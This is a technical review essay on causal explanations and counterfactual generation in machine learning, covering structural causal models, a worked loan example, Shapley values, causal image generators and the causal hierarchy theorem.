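# Causal models combined with generative AI for explainability: what is gained and what remains unresolved

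## What makes an explanation of an AI output causal?

Explainable AI research looks for the reasons behind the outputs of machine learning systems too complex for people to follow directly. A doctor may want to know why a classifier flagged a scan, and a refused loan applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. Many methods answer by listing features that tend to occur with a given output. A causal explanation goes further and states what would happen to the output if someone changed one of the factors it cites. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) takes this test from the philosopher James Woodward, who required a successful explanation to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different.

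Computing such an answer requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what, precise enough to work out the result of a change. The answer often has to be a picture or a passage of text, which also requires a generative model, one that produces new data such as images, text or table rows. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attempts to combine the two, gives the usual reason for doing so: deep generative models learn correlations among features, including spurious ones, whereas a causal model describes how data come about and so fits naturally inside a generator.

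### Graphs, equations and three kinds of question

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose formalism most of this research uses. The season affects how long a farmer runs the sprinkler and how much rain falls, and both affect how slippery the pavement gets. Rain is a mediator between season and pavement, meaning that the season affects the pavement through it. The season is also a confounder of sprinkler and pavement, meaning a common cause that would make them correlate even if neither affected the other.

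A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

variable = function of (its direct causes, its own noise term)

The noise term stands for every influence the graph leaves out. In the standard version, the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden confounders.

One can ask three kinds of question with such a model. An observational question is about cases as they occur, such as how slippery the pavement is on days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes. The sprinkler runs that long mostly in particular seasons, so the answer also reflects how much it rains in those seasons. An interventional question is about what happens when the variable is set from outside, written do(sprinkler = 10 minutes). Setting it this way removes the arrow from season to sprinkler and leaves the other equations unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues give another example, an espresso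 machine. The gauge reading is good evidence of the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case: given how slippery the pavement was that morning, would it have been slippery if the farmer had left the sprinkler off? Mathematically, an intervention averages over all the values the noise could take (*Causal Autoregressive Flows*, 2020), while a counterfactual conditions on what actually happened. In Pearl's three-step procedure for computing a counterfactual, abduction infers the noise from the facts of the case, action makes the change, and prediction recomputes everything downstream with the same noise.

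### A refused loan

Take a bank whose customers save according to the equation

savings = 0.5 × income + noise

A bank grants a loan if income + 2 × savings exceeds 10. An applicant with income 4 and savings 2.5 scores 4 + 5 = 9, so the bank refuses. Would the bank have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been 5?

In the first step, abduction, an income of 4 accounts for savings of 2, but the applicant has 2.5, so the noise is 0.5. This person saves a little more than the equation predicts. The action step sets income to 5. In the prediction step, savings become 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, the score becomes 5 + 6 = 11, and the bank grants the loan.

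If the arrow from income to savings is left out, the two are treated as separate inputs. With income at 5, savings stay at 2.5 and the score is exactly 10, not above it.

| Case | Income | Savings | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4 | 2.5 | 9 | Refusal |
| Income raised, savings follow | 5 | 3 | 11 | Loan |
| Income raised, savings held | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | Refusal |

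The bank's rule is the same in every row, but the explanation of the refusal differs. With the graph, one extra unit of income adds 2 to the score, 1 directly and 1 through savings, the mediator, so the applicant needed an income above 4.5. Without the graph, each extra unit adds only 1, so the applicant needed an income above 5.

The three kinds of question can be compared using the same example. If an intervention set every customer's income to 5, each would score 10 plus twice their own noise, so only those with positive noise would get the loan. For this applicant, no averaging is needed because abduction has already fixed the noise at 0.5. In observed data, customers with savings of 3 tend to earn more than customers with savings of 2.5. But if a gift raised this applicant's savings to 3, income would stay at 4 and the score would be 10, so the bank would still refuse the loan.

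The example simplifies one by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Their applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and succeeds if salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000. A search for the nearest successful applicant suggests a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance. Ignoring such effects can also lead to advice that doesn't work. A rice grower told that a higher paddy would increase the yield may move uphill and gain nothing, because the higher ground is colder. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on the changed features alone reproduces the suggested case only if those features don't affect others in the causal graph.

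According to *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), researchers in this field commonly treat features as independently adjustable inputs. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the general-purpose algorithms for producing counterfactual explanations and concluded that they have no causal basis and produce spurious correlations. This conclusion seems too broad. Someone who edits the income box and reruns the bank's rule has intervened on the rule's input. The resulting explanation, "above 5, with savings at 2.5", is a true causal statement about the rule, but it is misleading advice for a person whose savings will also change.

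Beckers adds that holding savings fixed is itself an intervention. An applicant told that an income of 5 is enough might reasonably spend the extra savings, and would then be in the bottom row of the table. He therefore proposes that an explanation should also list the variables that nobody may intervene on if it is to hold. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, adds that an explanation should include part of the causal model when the listener does not know it. "Your income was too low" is incomplete for an applicant who does not know that the calculation lets savings rise with income.

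This assumes that the savings equation is correct and that the applicant's noise would have stayed at 0.5. Records of incomes and savings cannot in general establish either assumption.

### Generators

Counterfactuals for two columns of numbers don't require a generative model, but those for a chest scan or a job application do, because no one can write down by hand what every pixel or word would have been. Four families of generative model are relevant, and they differ in how easily they allow abduction.

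A variational autoencoder's encoder turns each input into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from those numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the hidden distribution close to a simple one, so the inferred noise is approximate.

A normalising flow turns simple random noise into data through a chain of reversible steps. Running the steps backwards recovers the noise exactly. The savings equation is a very small flow, since subtracting half the income from the savings recovers the noise.

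A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data a little at a time, then generates new data by starting from pure noise and denoising it over many steps.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it.

### The world, the predictor and the generator

In the loan example so far, we could see the bank's rule. Usually the rule is a trained model that nobody can read, and "explaining the output" can then mean explaining at least three things: the world that produced the data, the predictive model that makes the decision, or the generative model that supplies the altered cases.

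A correct causal graph of the world does not show which inputs a predictor uses. The arrow from income to savings, for example, does not show whether a bank uses savings in its decisions. Suppose a second bank, with the same customers, ignores savings and grants a loan whenever income exceeds 4.5. Like the first bank, it refuses the applicant at income 4 and lends at income 5. As long as this applicant's savings follow income according to the equation, the two banks make the same decision at every income, so no counterfactual about income that respects the world's graph can distinguish them for this applicant. An unrealistic change can. If the applicant's savings are set to 3.5 while income stays at 4, the first bank's score rises to 11 and the second bank's decision does not change.

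Conversely, a predictor can rely on something that has no effect in the world. In Beckers's version of the loan story, people with very large savings rent a safe-deposit box at the bank. A model trained on past loans may learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Changing the box entry can then change the model's output, although renting a box doesn't make anyone creditworthy. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) describes a weather model and the television presenter who reads out its forecast. The two forecasts are identical, so data on them cannot show which one deserves the credit. An explanation of the world would credit the weather model, but if a predictor's only input is the presenter's words, an explanation of that predictor has to name the presenter.

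This ambiguity has caused a long argument over Shapley values, one of the most widely used ways of dividing credit for a prediction among its input features. They are computed by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averaging those changes over every possible order. The dispute is over how to fill in the features not yet revealed. The observational version uses values that normally accompany the known ones, while the interventional version chooses values without regard to the known ones.

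In the loan example, the interventional and observational versions give different explanations of the same score. If income and savings follow a joint normal distribution with means of 5 and 2.5, the average score is 10, and the applicant scores 1 below it. The interventional version assigns −1 to income and 0 to savings, since the applicant's savings are exactly average. The observational version assigns −1.5 to income and +0.5 to savings, because a person with an income of 4 would be expected to have savings of only 2. Both pairs add up to −1.

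Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither the interventional nor the observational version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data. They trained a linear model on US health survey records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist size. The interventional version correctly gave body mass index no credit, because the model did not include it, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with the features the model did include.

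They then compared interventional and observational Shapley values on two tasks. On records from a lending site, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top features one at a time with their average values. This lowered the predicted odds of default far more when they followed the interventional ranking. On gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

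The lending result is expected because it was measured against the model's own output, so it is not evidence about who would actually default. In the gene result, the observational version spreads credit among genes that vary together. This produces a better shortlist of genes to test, which is a statistical benefit rather than a causal finding. Part of the observational version's advantage also came from the type of linear model used, which keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the others. When a variant that keeps more of them was used, the model itself spread the credit. "Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, not to changing a person's income and observing the effect on their savings.

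*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for an account of the population and an account of the model to coincide in credit scoring. The model's probabilities must equal the true ones, the missing features must follow their real conditional distribution, and averages must be taken over probabilities, not their log odds. The paper's calculation of adverse action reasons, which a lender gives to a refused applicant, does not meet the last two conditions. Even if the two accounts agreed fully, they would show how strongly a characteristic indicates default but not whether changing it would prevent default.

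The generative model is a third system, with its own causal structure. A language model trained on the bank's records, written out as text with savings before income, will learn to generate a savings figure and then an income that fits it. Its rows may match the real ones perfectly, but if someone overwrites the savings figure partway through a row, the income that follows will change. Savings affect income inside this generator, which reverses the real causal direction, so an accurate account of how the generator works would misdescribe how people save.

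Researchers trying to explain a neural network can experiment on its mechanism, an advantage they seldom have with an economy. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points to work that probes causal structure in a model's internal components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) treats the layers of a network as the variables of a structural causal model and calls the tracing of its computations a case of exact causal discovery. But people cannot follow billions of small steps, so someone has to group them into larger variables that people can name.

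Karimi also sorts the questions that people ask. Some are about the world's causal model ("Why are most successful applicants male?"), some are about the AI model's own causal model, such as questions about a network's internal architecture, and some are about a single decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?"). He then offers two theorems that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to all of them. The theorems prove less than they seem to, because the paper defines a complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and the necessity proof assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions. The sufficiency claim also needs the predictor's own mechanism to be part of the causal model, since in the example of the two banks, the facts about how customers earn and save are compatible with either rule. Karimi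 presents the result as an ideal to approximate, concedes that the true model is rarely available, and allows that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Once it is clear what an explanation is about, one can ask whether it is accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which correctly report what produced the model's output, from plausible ones, which convince people. Later work relies on this distinction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

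If the second bank had a language model write its refusal letters, most readers would find "your savings were too low" sensible, but it would be false because that bank ignores savings. A true explanation of a model that relied on safe-deposit boxes would sound absurd. An explanation can also argue correctly for the right answer without accurately describing the model's decision process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that makes this distinction.

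To show why the difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. They also warn that asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, since anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model. Improved performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

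Some evidence suggests that faithfulness and plausibility rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by altering the internal activity of language models, had GPT-4o score the plausibility of their explanations, and found a positive correlation across models on two datasets. The paper cautions that its sample was small, and a language model, not a person, judged plausibility. A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one plausible explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach because any explanation simplifies. They ask for graded measures that can show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

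### Four ways of combining the two kinds of model

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, describes large generative models as a new opportunity for counterfactual explanations. It attributes the scarcity of causal methods to the difficulty of finding causes in observational data. Researchers have tried to combine causal and generative models in four ways, some of which predate the manifesto.

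- They build a causal graph into a generator, as *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) does with neural networks in place of hand-written equations, so that a change to one variable carries through to its effects in a picture of how the world would have looked.
- They use generated counterfactuals to test a separate predictive model, comparing its output on an original image or record with its output on the altered one.
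- They recover a causal graph of the generative model itself, by changing its prompts or its internal components and recording what follows.
- They connect a language model to a separate causal engine, which computes an answer about the world from an explicit graph and data, while the language model translates the question and the result into ordinary words.

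## How is a causal graph built into a generative model?

A generator with a built-in causal graph produces "what-if" images. For example, it can show how a person's brain would have looked if the person had been older, provided that the graph and the functions learned from data are right. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) distinguishes these images, which involve no classifier, from counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to an image that would alter a given classifier's prediction.

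*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of image edits that go wrong without a causal graph. When an ordinary image editor changes a bearded man's gender, it produces a woman with a beard, and when it makes a bald man young, it leaves him bald. An editor that follows a graph with arrows from gender to beard and from age to baldness also changes the beard and the hair.

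### One learned function for each variable

In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker start with a causal graph and a dataset that records every variable in it, both supplied by the user. They replace the hand-written equation for each variable with a trained function that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. Many generative models can learn such a function, but abduction also requires running each function backwards, from the recorded value to the noise.

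For variables that are single numbers, such as age or stroke thickness, they use normalising flows, with steps whose settings depend on the variable's causes:

value = f(noise; causes), so noise = f⁻¹(value; causes)

A flow recovers the noise exactly and also gives the exact probability density of each recorded value. This is the density of the corresponding noise divided by how much f stretches the noise at that point, since stretching spreads the same probability over a wider range. The researchers can therefore train f directly, by adjusting it to make the recorded data as probable as possible.

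Flows can handle images too, but every intermediate step must then be as large as the image, which takes a lot of computing. For images, the researchers use a variational autoencoder and split the noise into two parts. One part, z, is a short list of numbers for broad features such as handwriting style. The other part, u, has one number per pixel and holds whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. The encoder estimates z from the image and its causes, and this is the approximate step. Once z is fixed, u follows exactly. In the simplest version, the counterfactual image is then

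new image = original image + decoder(z, new causes) − decoder(z, old causes)

A plain autoencoder's decoder tends to produce blurry pictures. Here it supplies only the difference between two pictures, and the fine detail comes from the original. But anything the decoder does not link to the causes also stays in the picture, including details that should have changed.

### A digit with thicker strokes

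Pawlowski and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, which they altered so that thicker digits are also brighter. They wrote the true equations themselves:

thickness = 0.5 + thickness noise

brightness = 64 + 191 × S(2 × thickness − 5 + 0.5 × brightness noise)

S is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so brightness lies between 64 and 255. The image's own noise is an original MNIST digit, which the image equation redraws with the required thickness and brightness.

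Take a digit with thickness 2 and brightness 136. What would it have looked like with thickness 4?

Abduction starts from the brightness, 136. Since (136 − 64) / 191 is about 0.38, the input to S must have been about −0.5. Thickness contributes 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so the noise term contributes 0.5, which corresponds to a noise value of 1. With zero noise the brightness would be 115, so this digit is brighter than its thickness alone would make it. The encoder estimates the handwriting style, and the leftover pixels give u.

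The action step sets thickness to 4 and discards the thickness equation. In the prediction step, the input to S becomes 2 × 4 − 5 + 0.5 = 3.5, and brightness rises to 249. The decoder draws the digit twice in the same style, once with the old thickness and brightness and once with the new ones. The model then adds the difference between the two drawings to the original image. The result should be the same handwriting in thick, nearly white strokes. If the action step had set brightness instead, thickness would have stayed at 2, because no arrow runs from brightness to thickness.

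A model has to learn approximations of these equations from examples. Because the researchers knew the true equations, they could compute the correct counterfactual for each test digit, which is almost never possible outside a synthetic dataset. They compared three models with different arrows by adding 2 to the thickness of each digit and measuring the average error per pixel.

| Arrows in the model | Error when rebuilding the original | Error after adding 2 to thickness |
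|---|---|---|
| None into the image | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Thickness and brightness to image | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| The same, plus thickness to brightness | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The model with no arrows into the image left the image unchanged. The model without the arrow from thickness to brightness thickened the strokes but kept the old brightness, so the example digit would have stayed at 136. The model with the full graph did best, though its error was still about four times as large as when it rebuilt an unedited digit.

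In the middle column, all three models rebuilt the originals about equally well, and a model with a missing arrow did best. That model also scored better than the full model on the paper's lower bound for the probability of the recorded data. A user who chose the model that best fitted the data would therefore have picked the wrong graph. The experiment shows that supplying a correct graph improves counterfactuals, but it doesn't show how to find one.

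Pawlowski and colleagues built a model using 13,750 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The model also included age, sex, total brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Raising a person's age in the model made the ventricles slightly larger and the brain smaller, while changing ventricle volume directly had a much more local effect. Each edit preserved the individual brain's folds.

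These changes agree with what doctors know about ageing, but there was no correct answer to compare them with. The authors suggest using a second scan of the same person, taken some years later, as an approximation. They also say that any conclusion depends strictly on the assumed causal model, which rules out hidden confounders. Software had measured both volumes from the scans, so these "causes" of the image are proxies for the anatomy behind it.

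### Three tests without a correct answer

The true counterfactual is usually unavailable, so *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) tests for properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model.

*Composition* means that the model should return the same image when nothing is changed. The test infers the noise, skips the action step, regenerates the image and measures its distance from the original. Repeating this cycle makes small errors visible.

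*Effectiveness* means that a variable set to a value has that value afterwards. If someone sets stroke thickness to 4, the strokes in the new image should measure 4.

*Reversibility* means that undoing a change should restore the original image, for example when thickness goes from 2 to 4 and back to 2. This test applies only when each image corresponds to a single noise value, which Monteiro and colleagues note is hard to establish for real data.

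Two deliberately bad generators show why one test is not enough. A program that returns every image unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility, but when Monteiro and colleagues requested a different digit, a classifier found the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. An autoencoder with its encoder removed draws a new digit each time. It produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition error was 19.0 because it kept nothing of the original. With the encoder restored, the composition error rose from 6.0 after one cycle to 17.4 after ten, as small losses accumulated until the image was close to a random digit.

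They also used the tests to measure the damage from confounding. In one dataset, each digit had its own typical colour, which varied only within a narrow range. Autoencoders trained on it could not change the digit without also changing the colour, and their colour errors rose from under 2 percentage points to between 10 and 14. Resampling the training data to break the link between digit and colour reduced the error only to 6 or 7 points, because many combinations of digit and colour never occurred. When 1% of the training images had randomly chosen colours, the same resampling reduced the error to about 2 or 3 points.

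A model with the wrong graph can still pass all three tests, because they only check whether its images fit the declared graph. Suppose a model has no arrow from thickness to brightness, so it thickens the digit to 4 and leaves the brightness at 136. It can still return the original when nothing changes, produce strokes that measure 4, keep the brightness its graph predicts, and restore the original when the change is reversed. Even the right graph may not determine a unique counterfactual.

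### Sharper images and a new trade-off

Later research aimed at larger and sharper images. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has several layers of hidden numbers instead of one. These layers can store so much of an image that the decoder may reach a good training score without using the causes, and editing a cause then has little effect on the image.

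Monteiro and colleagues found the same problem in photographs of faces, where abduction that keeps more of the original can make the edit harder to carry out. Their hierarchical model had 42 groups of hidden numbers. When they inferred all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7, but edits to smiling reached an F1 score of only 0.848. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) When they inferred only 8 groups and sampled the rest afresh, F1 rose to 0.933, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

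In 2024 Melistas and colleagues compared the plain autoencoder, the hierarchical one and a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They used altered MNIST digits, celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, and brain scans from an Alzheimer's study. After the researchers changed the digit, a classifier detected the requested digit in 97% of the hierarchical model's images, 78% of the plain autoencoder's and 45% of the adversarial network's. When they requested a smaller ventricle volume in a brain scan, the hierarchical model shrank the ventricles, the plain autoencoder left them unchanged and the adversarial network enlarged them.

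The hierarchical model was not the best on every measure. With the larger of two graphs for faces, the adversarial network produced more realistic images, although it altered people's identities and backgrounds. The plain autoencoder was better at preserving which slice of the brain a scan showed. At 256 × 256 pixels, even the hierarchical model failed.

### Inferring the noise of a diffusion model

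Melistas and colleagues left diffusion models out of their main comparison, although these models already produced some of the best images. Earlier researchers had used them for counterfactuals with one variable affecting the image, but not with larger graphs, and there was no straightforward way to infer the noise with a diffusion model.

An ordinary diffusion model adds fresh randomness at each denoising step, so no single starting noise accounts for a finished image. A deterministic variant removes this randomness, so its steps can run in reverse to recover the starting noise from an image. But each reverse step needs the network's noise estimate for a noisier image that has not been computed yet, so it uses the estimate for the current image instead. The recovered noise would be exact only if the estimates were perfect. It is also as large as the image, mostly encodes layout and structure,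 and does not explicitly preserve a person's identity while the model denoises the edited picture.

In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) call this reverse run *spatial abduction* and extend it to several causes, which may be categories or continuous numbers. They also add *semantic abduction*, in which an encoder compresses the original image into a second noise term, a list of numbers for high-level features. The diffusion model receives this list along with the causes at every denoising step. The list stays the same when the causes change, so the model still has information about which face or digit to draw.

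Diffusion models can also produce images that hardly depend on the causes, and Rasal and colleagues counter this with guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, with and without the conditions (the causes and the semantic list), and exaggerates the difference:

estimate = without conditions + w × (with conditions − without conditions)

A weight w above 1 strengthens the edit but also makes the image less like the original. A third method, *dynamic abduction*, adjusts the "without conditions" input at each step to keep the guided image close to the path recovered from the original. This preserved backgrounds, hairstyles and skin tone better, and took about three minutes per image.

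Their digit experiment used a graph in which the digit also affects its slant. The table gives the results of changing the digit. Errors are pixel differences on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Requested digit found | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 94.9% | 1.81 | 2.44 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 95.3% | 0.008 | 1.62 |
| Spatial diffusion, w = 3 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 5.70 |
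| Semantic diffusion, no guidance | 83.0% | 0.14 | 5.60 |
| Semantic diffusion, w = 1.5 | 97.7% | 0.94 | 4.33 |
| Semantic diffusion, w = 3 | 99.8% | 2.17 | 5.35 |

Guided diffusion made the edit most reliably, and semantic abduction recovered some of the identity lost through guidance, but the hierarchical autoencoder still preserved the original far better on both measures. On these digits, diffusion shifted the trade-off between making the edit and preserving the original but did not remove it. An earlier diffusion method, tested with a simpler graph, was at the other extreme. It had the lowest reversibility error in its comparison, but it produced the requested digit only 17% of the time, so there was little change to reverse.

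Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses in 64 × 64 pixel images of celebrity faces, with w = 2. Spatial abduction gave an F1 of 0.99 and a distance of 0.171 from the original image on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed by a neural network. Semantic abduction gave an F1 of 0.97 and a distance of 0.096. The slightly lower F1 seems worth accepting for the smaller change to the image if the person needs to remain recognisable.

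They also trained the semantic version on mammograms, using a dataset in which researchers had labelled skin markers by hand, with 22,012 affected scans. Radiology staff put these small triangles and circles on the skin, and earlier research had found that classifiers associate them with cancer. The model removed 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles while holding breast density and cancer status fixed. The images were 192 × 192 pixels, which is still small for a mammogram.

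### Taking the graph from a pretrained model

All these methods need someone to draw a graph, label every training image and train a generator. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (May 2026), Komanduri and Wu try to avoid all three steps by using foundation models, which are large models that other organisations have already trained for general use. Their pipeline has three parts.

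Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, first lists the concepts in a picture and draws a causal graph between them. It then proposes a change to one concept and works out new values for the concepts downstream. If the weather changes from rainy to sunny, wet hair becomes dry. Finally, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL recovers the original picture's noise and redraws the picture. To keep the edit local, Komanduri and Wu use the generator's attention maps, which show what parts of an image respond to each word. They strengthen the edit in the regions tied to the changed concepts and suppress it elsewhere.

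The evaluation compared the pipeline with two standard methods on 150 images, half of them celebrity faces and half everyday scenes. Both methods recover an image's noise and redraw the image from a new prompt. A model that reads images checked whether each intended value was visible.

| Method | Intended values visible (score from 0 to 1) | Visual distance from original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.767 | 0.480 |
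| DDPM inversion | 0.705 | 0.214 |
| Komanduri and Wu | 0.808 | 0.187 |

The pipeline was better on both measures, but the two standard methods received prompts containing all the concepts, including the downstream changes that Qwen3-VL had worked out. The methods differed in how they edited the image, so the gain is evidence for the local editing and not for the graph. Komanduri and Wu did not compare the graphs with any reference. They rely on a conjecture from earlier research that foundation models learn causal facts from their training data without learning the underlying mechanisms.

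The pipeline is also less of a causal model than the earlier ones, because it has arrows between concepts but no equations or noise terms for them. In the loan example, abduction carried the applicant's own saving habits over to the new case. Here, Qwen3-VL generates a plausible new value for each concept, and only the image's noise comes from the original. Komanduri and Wu present the work as a demonstration of concept, which seems right.

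### Scoring an edit with another trained model

Measuring effectiveness requires reading a variable's value from the edited image. For digits, a short program can measure thickness or brightness. For age, smiling or ventricle volume, researchers usually train a second network, which Monteiro and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, and treat its output as the true value.

Such a network can learn the wrong cue. If sevens are usually blue in the training data, a classifier may learn to recognise them partly by colour. An edit meant to turn a three into a seven may then count as a success even if it only turns the three blue. When Monteiro and colleagues trained pseudo-oracles on digits with linked colours, digit accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7% and colour error rose from 1.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Resampling partly reversed both changes, to 96.7% and 4.1 points.

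The pseudo-oracles' ranking of the generators barely changed, even with much simpler scorers. This is evidence that the scores can be used to compare generators, at least on coloured digits. It does not show that "95% effective" can be trusted as an absolute figure, particularly for medical images, where nobody may know which shortcuts the scorer has learned.

Melistas and colleagues report a score that is hard to interpret. After edits to age in their larger face graph, the F1 score for baldness was about 0.02 for all three generators. They attribute the low scores to the rarity of bald people in the training data. But after edits to gender, the hierarchical model's F1 score for baldness was 0.86, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The generator may have drawn the hair wrongly, the classifier may have misread it, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

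Classifier scores can also mislead when classifiers help to produce the images. Melistas and colleagues added a training stage that used classifiers to correct the hierarchical model's output so that it would respond to edits of faces. Guidance in diffusion models similarly pushes an image towards whatever the model itself associates with the requested value. If the scoring classifier relies on the same cues, the image can score highly without looking right to a person. Human judgements, direct measurements or later scans of the same patient would give more independent evidence.

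Komanduri and Wu replaced the classifier with a general model that reads images, which avoids training a scorer for each variable. They gave it the prompt used to generate the image, the change made, and a list of values to look for, which another model had proposed. A high score therefore means that the image matches the proposed values, but does not establish whether sunny weather would really have had those effects.

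### What the user can inspect

The graph makes some of the generator's assumptions visible. A user can see that the model assumes thickness affects brightness, and can remove that arrow and retrain the model, as in the comparison of the three models of digits. In an ordinary image editor, the corresponding assumption is implicit in the training data and the network's weights.

Some of the functions behind the arrows are much easier to understand than others. In the digit model, the function for brightness is a short chain of simple steps, and thickness enters through a linear step whose learned coefficients can be read directly. The function for the image passes thickness, brightness and 16 hidden numbers for style through layers of up to 1,024 units. The graph restricts what goes into this network, but it does not show how the network turns those inputs into pixels or guarantee that the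 network keeps their effects separate.

Rasal and colleagues had this problem with images of faces. Their graph contained smiling, an open mouth and glasses, but in early experiments changing smiling sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses, which the graph did not imply. The network had learned correlations from the photographs. The researchers looked at the pictures to find which labels were missing, then reduced the problem by adding gender, lipstick, baldness and hats as further causes of the image.

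## When do data settle what a counterfactual would have been?

A generator with the right graph and unlimited training data can reproduce every pattern in those data and still give the wrong counterfactual. Adding experimental results does not always fix this. An example with a coin toss shows why.

### Two models that fit the same trial

Suppose a trial assigns a treatment at random. X is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 for patients who recover. The noise U is a separate fair coin toss for each patient, with the value 0 or 1. Here are two possible models of recovery:

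first model: Y = U

second model: Y = X XOR U

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the first model, the treatment has no effect. In the second, it reverses every patient's result, so patients with U = 0 recover only with the treatment and patients with U = 1 recover only without it.

Now take an untreated patient who did not recover, so X = 0 and Y = 0. Would this patient have recovered with the treatment?

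| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with treatment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recovery rate without treatment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| This patient's noise | 0 | 0 |
| This patient's result with treatment | No recovery | Recovery |

A trial of any size would produce the same recovery rates under both models, but the claim "this patient stayed ill for lack of treatment" is false in the first model and true in the second.

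Many other models also fit the trial data. If the treatment reverses the outcome for a random share q of patients and does nothing for the others, both recovery rates are still one half, and this patient would have recovered with probability q. The trial is compatible with every value of q from 0 to 1. A generator fitted to the trial would still produce an answer, but that answer would depend on the generator's architecture and training, not on anything the trial measured.

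### The causal hierarchy theorem

The coin example is typical. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) arrange causal questions in three layers, with observational questions at the bottom, interventional ones in the middle and counterfactual ones at the top. They prove that even complete knowledge of one layer almost never determines the layers above it, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem.

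The precise version of the theorem covers acyclic structural causal models with finitely many observed variables, each taking finitely many values. Given one such model as the truth, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on the whole lower layer also agrees with it on the whole higher layer. Each model corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its counterfactual probabilities, so models with the same counterfactuals share a point. These points fill a convex region, and by the theorem, the points where any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero in that region.

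Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area. "Almost always" therefore means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the region has zero probability of a collapse.

Experiments sometimes settle what a counterfactual would have been. If X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it, experiments show Y matching X every time, which rules out any other mechanism. Observations alone never settle all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observations but different effects of interventions.

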